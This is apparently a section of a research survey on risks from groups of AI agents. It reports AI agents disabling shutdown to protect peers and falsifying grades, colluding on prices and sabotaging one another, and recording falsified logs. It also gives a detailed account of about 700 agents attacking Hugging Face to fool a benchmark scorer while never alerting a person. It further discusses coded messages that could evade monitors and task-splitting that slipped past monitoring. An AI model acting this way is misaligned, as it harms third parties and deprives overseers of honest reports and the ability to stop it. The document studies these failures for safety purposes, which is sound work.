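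An open refusal is much less harmful to control than secret sabotage. A person who sees a refusal can overrule it or get the job done another way. A false grade keeps people from seeing what is happening, which they need to do before they can correct or stop it.

Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when it had a peer. If tested only on its own, it would have appeared almost always corrigible. This result shows, in a real model, the weakness in the first premise of the inference from well-behaved agents to a well-behaved team, although the cause is probably different from the calculations in the off-switch game. Some of the written reasoning described the agent's survival as important for its partner.

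A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed that models favor agents with which they have a good history, but did not reproduce the size of the effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team repeated their own experiment with that model, they also got different results, possibly because Google had since changed the model.

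The replication also replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the person about as much as the agent, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. Neither study identifies the cause, but the models may be extending a general reluctance to harm a colleague to cases where it doesn't belong, or playing a role suggested by the story.

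The wording of a test can also make a large difference. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. Most of that behaviour came from instructions that stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and it almost disappeared without them. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says her team's instructions contained no such language. But they did describe how trustworthy the models' peer had been, and real agents may not have such a clear record in their context.

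Even so, the result matters for teams in which one agent grades or supervises another, because a supervisor that can work out the consequences of a bad grade may not grade honestly. Developers could leave those consequences out of the supervisor's context, or have a person or a fixed program decide on shutdowns, although neither study tested these measures.

Training agents to disregard their peers is riskier. Agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 cited what other agents were doing as a reason to continue, which supports making agents harder to influence. But Anderson warns that an agent trained to resist pressure from other agents may hold its current goal more firmly in general, including when a person tries to change it.

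## Collusion, conformity and conflict among agents

An agent may join its peers in harmful conduct if it follows them too readily, or fight them over shared resources if it disregards them. Developers have to avoid both problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Four kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though a compromise could leave them all better off. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people relied on them to compete or work separately. In a fourth pattern, *conformity*, agents all make the same choice, good or bad. Conformity can overlap with any of the other three.

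| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The price agent and the grid agent each wait for the other to settle the number of buses |
| Conflict | Agents for two towns bid against each other for the same forty buses until both have overspent |
| Collusion | Agents for rival bus makers agree not to sell below a certain price |
| Conformity | Agents for ten towns all order from the same maker, which can supply only three |

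The same message can be teamwork in one setting and collusion in another. Three agents working for one council are doing their job when they share bus prices, but if they were rivals bidding for the same contract, sharing their bids would be collusion. Collusion is often also *unsanctioned coordination*, meaning cooperation between agents that their operators did not intend or permit. But some operators might welcome collusion, such as a bus maker whose agent fixes prices.

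Conformity can arise with or without contact between agents. Two agents that run on the same model and read similar text may make the same choice independently, or one may copy the other. Cutting off communication between them prevents copying but not independent agreement.

### Agents that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when thousands of options would do. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents in another group were each told to build something impressive on their own, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems,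 although they could have warned one another.

A shared habit helps when agents need to meet, because they may look in the same folder without having agreed on it, but it is harmful when they need to spread out. If 30 agents each choose one of 30 time slots on a machine at random, they fill about 19 slots on average, whereas if 18 of them choose the same slot, the group fills at most 13.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that sends requests more often improves its own chance of getting the next free place, but when every agent does so, hardly any work gets through.

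Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate. Agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. Although they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different contexts and run on different companies' models. That should help, but the research on correlated errors found that models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes.

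### Price-fixing through a public list

The clearest collusion in these experiments came from a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In its simplest form, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to the wholesale price.

Suppose four sellers buy at 10 and sell at 15 to 100 customers, who always choose the cheapest offer. If the sellers share the customers equally, each earns $25 \times 5 = 125$. A seller that drops to 14 while the others stay at 15 gets every customer and earns 400. But if the others match the cut before anyone buys, each earns only $25 \times 4 = 100$. Sellers therefore have no reason to cut their prices when the others reliably match them.

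When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed them.

Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs also end up at one price. Stronger evidence would be a price that stays well above cost. Still, the result suggests that blocking messages between agents may not prevent collusion, because sellers could coordinate through prices, which must stay visible for a market to work.

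### Three agents and one codebase

Unlike the pricing agents, agents with incompatible instructions often did not find a common interest quickly. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, disabled the rivals' accounts, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on and included self-replicating malware.

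The models differed in how the fights ended. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs one agent locked out the others or the fight did not end. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. Some other fights ended because all but one of the agents gave up.

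The 98% figure measures only how fights ended, not the damage done before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and made peace. A more capable model can carry out a hostile step faster, so better endings don't guarantee less harm.

Agents can also reach a truce by settling a question that belonged to their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which of three languages made the program fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but still favour Rust.

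The experiment gave the agents wide powers over a shared machine, including the power to disable one another's accounts. A developer could prevent much of the sabotage by withholding those powers, whatever the agents' dispositions. But the agents' instructions would still be incompatible, and someone would have to notice the conflict.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Incompatible instructions are an extreme case. More often, users' requests conflict only partly and leave room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied such cases in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team of agents that each served one user and could exchange messages.

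In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to reschedule a routine patient. The table shows average results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
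|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the token budget, agents in larger teams tended to do nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The remaining problem was that no agent was responsible for deciding whose jobs mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to rank jobs by value, Claude teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

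Some agents made decisions at their peers' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group may therefore gain from conduct that the affected users would reasonably object to, and a single group score does not show this.

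The group meals failed mainly because agents ordered too early. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the message with the request, but the message was in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Rerunning the failed Opus 5 runs fixed 46% of them, while adding a software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%. Letting only a leader place the order fixed 47%, so having a leader made almost no difference here, although it had helped with the token budget.

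More communication didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when agents had only the shared patient notes and the calendar, but in 70% when they could also message one another. Clearer instructions, mainly to book urgent patients that day and not send them elsewhere, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams with messaging to 95%. The coordinator succeeded in only 84% of cases, but it worked without the new instructions.

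The coordinator has every request in one context, so its lead fits the earlier evidence that performance suffers when facts one agent could hold are split among several. But people often can't use a coordinator. Two companies bidding for the same machine time will not hand their plans to one agent, and agents that meet in a shared codebase may have no common operator to appoint one.

### Remedies that work against each other

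Training agents to be more cooperative creates a risk, because an agent that readily takes on a task from a peer will also take on a harmful one. Anderson argues that training agents purely to cooperate makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them in competition encourages exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to joint work creates another problem, because agents then gain by exaggerating what they did or hiding it so that others can't take the credit.

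To make Claude harder to exploit, Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and added training specific to business. This combination led Claude to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. According to Anderson, these behaviours disappeared once Anthropic left both kinds of training out for Opus 4.8. It is unclear how much each kind contributed.

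Agents can also have difficulty judging which other agents to trust. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any of them might lie. Because the reports overlapped, an attentive agent could catch the liar contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed at about 85%.

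More scepticism would help agents in this test but hurt them in the hidden-facts experiment described earlier, where they had to believe a single peer against the consensus. Mythos 5 still did best in both tests. It seems to have been better at judging when to trust a peer, which is more useful than being generally more trusting or more sceptical.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main source on their conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 of their records, mostly with the help of AI agents.

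Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the first messages between agents to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on tasks that the test environment made impossible. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software repository and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the message board, fixed a flaw in the repository by 6 July and resumed its work, believing it had solved the problem. Two days later, agents had a new board that worked differently.

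Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, and its instructions ruled out other methods. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

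Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same repository and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Newcomers expressed excitement in their reasoning traces ("We've found other agents!") and understood terse messages that would have baffled an outsider. METR suggests that they understood these messages because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

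About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived that became the board's coordinator. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder shared its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to other agents, which often delegated parts of it. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

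The agents also developed rules. They named owners for shared files, asked others to hold off, and let one another veto risky steps. This sometimes worked. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first complied. But in another case, an agent announced a plan, allowed 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

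On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another confirmed it. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Other agents took over coordination and divided the attack into specialised parts. About 700 agents took part, and they reached private databases and code.

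Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

### What the agents were looking for

The agents were all trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without breaking into the practice programs. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Much of their work on the board went into finding a way to fool that scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about it.

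The agents attacked another company's systems to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on. According to METR, they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. Most agents gave several.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
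| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent's written reason may not be what caused its action. But the gap between the scorer and the lower-ranked reasons is wide enough that some mislabelling would not change the order. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and wrote only that it might reveal something useful.

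According to the records, agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, and METR found none that concluded it was part of the task. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another avoided steps that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent continued after summing up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it".

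No agent alerted a person. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some of them reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to report, though they didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group as the authority.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but could produce information for the group. For example, one agent's run would end when it submitted an answer, so it could not learn by itself what happened during scoring. Agents arranged for information to reach the board after submission, and so learned things that no agent could have learned alone. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have, although the group did not reach its main aim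 during the period METR studied.

### The conditions that made it possible

The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as a valuable trait that can also amplify misalignment. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they put in more effort.

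OpenAI had also deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests, as Anderson notes, and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Both choices make sense when the aim is to measure what a model can do, but without monitoring, nobody was in a position to notice hundreds of agents converging on one target. The agents could communicate through a shared repository, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

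These conditions made the attack possible, and removing any of them might have prevented it. They don't explain why so many agents joined it when they had separate tasks, had not been told to cooperate, and clearly understood that the attack was out of bounds.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that developers increasingly train models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator, and this training rewards accepting assignments from another agent. OpenAI believes this played an important part, according to Anderson, and Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, writes that the company was training the model both to collaborate with other agents and to be highly persistent. Such training would help explain why agents so easily accepted work from a stranger. One agent that hesitated over a costly experiment wrote that "we should obey collective". But only 25 of the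 100 joiners mentioned an assignment, so obedience to direct requests can't fully explain why agents joined.

Another is strong *reward-seeking*, a tendency to pursue a high score by whatever method works. Both the agents' interest in the scorer and their training support it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes got rewards for it. One agent broke through to the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

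Reward-seeking is a weaker explanation for why some agents sacrificed their own tasks. Many of them, however, no longer expected to score well. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" before it gave up a large remaining budget. An agent with nothing left to gain loses little by helping, so the sacrifice is weaker evidence of loyalty than it first appears. Something besides the agent's own score must still explain why it helped, because it could also have done nothing.

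The remaining explanation is imitation, with agents treating their peers' conduct as evidence that the attack was acceptable or useful. The rapid rise from 20% to more than 90% looks like a crowd effect, and some agents explicitly cited their peers. But the rise followed proof that the attack worked, which would also attract agents that cared only about their score. Anderson points out that most of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have collected agents inclined to join anyway. Copies of one model in the same situation might also have made the same choice without influencing one another.

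In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, used online accounts that other agents had created, and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's training, although Anderson considers this coordination less serious and thinks Anthropic probably trains sub-agents in a similar way.

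Controlled experiments could distinguish between the explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about how many agents would join a simulated attack.

| Change | Sub-agent training | Reward-seeking | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a version of the model without sub-agent work | Fewer join | Little change | Little change |
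| Make clear that the attack cannot affect any score | Little change | Fewer join | Little change |
| Keep the board's assignments but hide how many others have joined | Little change | Little change | Fewer join |
| Give one agent the same findings in a file, with no sign of other agents | Fewer join | Little change | Fewer join |

If several of these changes reduced participation, the causes would probably be working together. For instance, an agent might look for a way to cheat because it was trained on rewards, then stay with the attack because its peers did. Researchers could test this by making two of the changes at once and measuring whether participation falls by more than expected from their separate effects.

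What developers should do would depend on the main cause. If it is sub-agent training, they could train agents to accept work only from an orchestrator that a person has authorised. If it is reward-seeking, it would help more to remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding forbidden methods. If it is imitation, agents would need practice at refusing when their peers have already agreed, even though, as discussed earlier, this might make them less corrigible.

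METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, is still available. If researchers reproduced the behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol agents, they could begin to test the explanations without the original model.

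## Interpretability: explaining what a group of agents did

*Interpretability* is the ability to explain why a system did what it did, from its internal states or its written record. A group of agents usually leaves a longer written record than a single agent, but this does not always make its behavior easier to explain. For example, thousands of messages and reasoning traces from the Hugging Face attack were not enough to settle why so many agents joined it.

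### Three questions

People who ask for an explanation may want to know three different things:

- **What happens inside one model?** The answer describes the numbers that the network calculates between its input and its output.
- **Why did one agent act as it did?** The answer refers to its instructions, the text in its context and its reasoning trace.
- **Why did the group produce its result?** The answer has to cover who sent what to whom, in what order, and which changes would have led to a different result.

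Suppose the grid agent reads a draft of the bus report that lists forty buses with 300-kilowatt-hour batteries. Charging them all in an eight-hour night takes $40 \times 300 / 8 = 1{,}500$ kilowatts. The depot's connection can supply 1,600, so the agent approves the plan. Later, the price agent finds a better offer for buses with 400-kilowatt-hour batteries and changes the draft. Charging now takes 2,000 kilowatts, so the council receives a plan for more charging than its depot can supply overnight.

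The plan failed because the price agent changed the buses after the grid agent had checked them, and no agent checked again. If the grid agent had opened the file an hour later, the same model with the same instructions would have caught the problem. A researcher could explain how each model calculated its answer, and why each agent's decision was reasonable given the text in its context, without finding this cause.

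*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that, in automated systems generally, interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed.

Monitoring that checks one agent's record at a time can identify every task correctly and still miss what the tasks are for, and attackers can take advantage of this. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign when the work was spread out in this way.

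### The case that groups are easier to understand

Some researchers expect systems with many parts to be easier to understand than one large model. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can understand what a narrow AI service does without understanding its algorithm, because they know its task, its inputs and its outputs. In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents are comparatively easy to interpret because they store their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language.

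Applied to a group, the argument runs as follows:

1. One agent can affect another only through messages, files or a shared environment.
2. People can read the messages and files and observe the environment.
3. People can therefore trace how the agents influenced one another, even if they can't explain what happens inside any of the models.

The first premise gives messages an advantage over a reasoning trace. A trace can omit something that affected the model's answer, because the answer also depends on internal states that nobody reads. If a message is the only link between two agents, it must contain everything the second learned from the first. Narrow roles also leave fewer possible explanations. If the price agent never had access to the depot's records, it can't have taken the charging capacity from them.

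A developer can also test whether a message affected the result by changing it and running the group again from that point. The equivalent experiment on a single model requires changing internal states whose meaning may be unclear.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. METR reconstructed much of what happened by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But a single agent also writes a readable trace, and it leaves one record instead of hundreds. A group's advantage depends on whether people have time to read the records, can find the steps that mattered, and understand the language of the messages. It also depends on whether the records are complete and true.

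### Six days and 1,300 records

METR's investigation involved too much text for one person to read. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens each, they would total 1.3 billion. At 20,000 tokens an hour, one person would need 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them.

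The investigators had only six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. This used about $400,000 of OpenAI API credits, or roughly $300 per record. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for the investigators to check in detail.

METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but short extracts were hard to interpret without context.

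The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated how serious the conduct was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

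GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to report on what its own copies had done. They found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using an analysis model from a different developer would reduce this risk, although different models can share blind spots.

The choice of records also affected the results. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can't show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 records, selected because an agent had interacted with the board. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit.

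The records had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them to establish the order of events. They checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Because OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, they could not run the same agent with a slightly different context to test which part of the context had influenced its decision.

Some records were incomplete and agents had falsified parts of others, so even someone who read and understood every record could not have relied on all of them.

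Despite these limits, METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI agents. It also expects that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. For large groups of agents, people may therefore have to choose between a slow explanation they can check and a fast one they partly have to trust.

### Naming the kind of failure

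Developers usually have a more limited question than METR did, such as why a team of agents gave a wrong answer. They can start by sorting failures by type. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) contains 14 types in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes a collection of 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks, organised using MAST.

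Trained people can apply these categories consistently. Three annotators independently labelled 15 records and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For example, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed 94% of the time. But 15 records is a small sample, and agreeing on the type of failure is easier than agreeing on where it began.

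In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators' agreement was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number that either had used. The study also found that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, rather than the mistake itself. Agents kept their old answer even after receiving corrections or new evidence during the discussion.

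### Finding the step that caused it

*Failure attribution* means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they blame the earliest. With $C$ as the set of decisive errors, each consisting of an agent $i$ and a step $t$, the answer is

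$$(i^*,t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\in C}{\arg\min}\; t$$

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it received the whole log at once. It identified the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero.

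Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on parts of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs (about 9 steps on average) and 82.1% of the long ones (about 29). In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open model reads the log, and a small trained network scores each step from that model's internal states. The table compares how often each method found the right step.

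| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| ReCast, 2026 | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The best methods of 2026 find the step in about half of the short logs and two fifths of the long ones. Small differences between the methods' scores mean little, because the studies used different parts of the dataset. The scores for the two newer models are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, in which case one more correct answer on a long log would add 3.6 points.

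ReCast scored much higher on two other benchmarks, 84.1% and 91.4%, after training on data from both. On two groups of failures from a benchmark it had not trained on, it scored 35.7% and 27.0%. A developer with many labelled failures from one system might therefore be able to train a good diagnostic tool for it, but these results give little reason to expect the tool to work on a different system.

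### When there is no single cause

Some of these errors may come from assuming that every failure has one correct explanation. In the bus example, one expert might blame the price agent for changing the buses without telling anyone, while another might blame the editor for not asking for a new check. Either correction would have saved the plan.

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 records without being told what to count as a correct strategy. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure. In one example, the answer depended on whether the agents should have searched the web or written code first. Sampling a model's answers several times produced explanations that matched many of the experts' different views. The paper concludes that models scored low on earlier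 benchmarks because of the single-answer format rather than the models' limitations.

That seems only partly right. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 score much higher than GPT-4o on the same kind of labels. If the labels were mostly arbitrary, better models would have gained little, unless they had learned the answers from the public dataset. More likely, older models were bad at the task and even a perfect method could not match every label.

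The definition of a decisive error also becomes unclear when two mistakes are each enough to cause a failure. Suppose, for example, that the price agent chooses buses that are too large for the depot and the grid agent later misreads the depot's capacity. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are also correct once the first mistake is fixed, so they would blame the price agent. Jin and colleagues define the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. If the grid agent then makes its mistake anyway, the plan still fails, and neither mistake counts as decisive.

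This problem is likely to be common in teams that run on one model, since their members tend to make the same mistakes, and it is worse in large groups. Correcting only one agent in the Hugging Face attack would, in most cases, probably not have prevented it, so an explanation has to refer to conditions the agents shared, such as the impossible tasks. Diffusion of responsibility creates a similar difficulty, because the cause is a check that no agent made, which does not appear as a step in the log.

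Automatic judges also add some uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal and that AI judges given identical inputs can disagree about why a run failed. Totals over many failures may be more useful than any single diagnosis to a developer deciding what to repair. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, all the methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, although they were often wrong about individual cases.

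### Messages that drift from plain language

Everything so far has assumed that people can read the messages. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used English words in ways that outsiders could easily misunderstand. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained in a forbidden way, and called the scorer "causal" if it checked how an agent had reached its answer. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

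Part of the reason was that the agents had to post their messages as folder names, so they joined abbreviated words with underscores. The case shows that a group can develop its own vocabulary within days, and that someone with access to every message may still misread them. It is not evidence that training had changed the agents' language.

Training could make the problem worse. Anderson argues that limiting tokens and turns when training agents to work together rewards efficient messages, which may be harder for people to read. Suppose a team earns 1 point for a correct result and loses 0.001 points for every token in its messages, whether or not a person can understand them. A clear message of 200 tokens loses the team 0.2 points, and a coded one of 20 tokens loses it 0.02. The team scores higher on average with the coded message as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than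 18 percentage points.

Adding a second model to penalise suspicious messages may not solve this. If the conduct behind the messages still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide it in messages that look ordinary. Anderson warns that agents could develop hidden codes that monitors miss.

This prediction is based on how training works, not on measurements of how much the language has changed. To measure the change, researchers could save messages from several stages of joint training and show them to people and to a model that had not taken part. If these outsiders became worse at predicting what the receiving agent would do next, but the team's own agents did not, the messages would have become less readable. A control group trained the same way but without a penalty for token use would show whether the pressure to be brief was responsible.

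### Communication without text

Some researchers have removed the text on purpose. In *latent communication*, models exchange internal numerical states instead of written messages.

An ordinary language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through many layers. Each layer calculates further lists, called keys and values, which the model uses to take earlier text into account. The model stores these in a *cache* to avoid recalculating them. The last layer produces a list $h$, called the hidden state, which the model uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token before picking one. When one agent sends text to another, the receiving agent gets only the chosen tokens and has to calculate its own internal states from them.

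Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, passes cached states from one model to another. Most methods of this kind need extra training to make one model's states usable by another. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method that needs no training, LatentMAS. It works like this:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions and calculates a hidden state $h$.
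2. Instead of choosing a token, it converts the state into the format of an input, $e = hW_a$, where $W_a$ is a table of numbers calculated once from the model's own parameters.
3. It feeds $e$ back in as if it were the next token and repeats this, typically 40 to 80 times. These are its "latent thoughts".
4. It passes its cache, which covers both the text it read and its latent thoughts, to the second agent.
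5. The second agent places this cache in front of its own and continues in the same way. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams that exchanged text, using nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They tested both a chain of four agents and a group of specialists with a summariser.

| Average change from a text-based team | Chain | Specialists |
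|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2.8% | +4.6% |
| Speed | 4 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |
| Output tokens | −70.8% | −83.7% |

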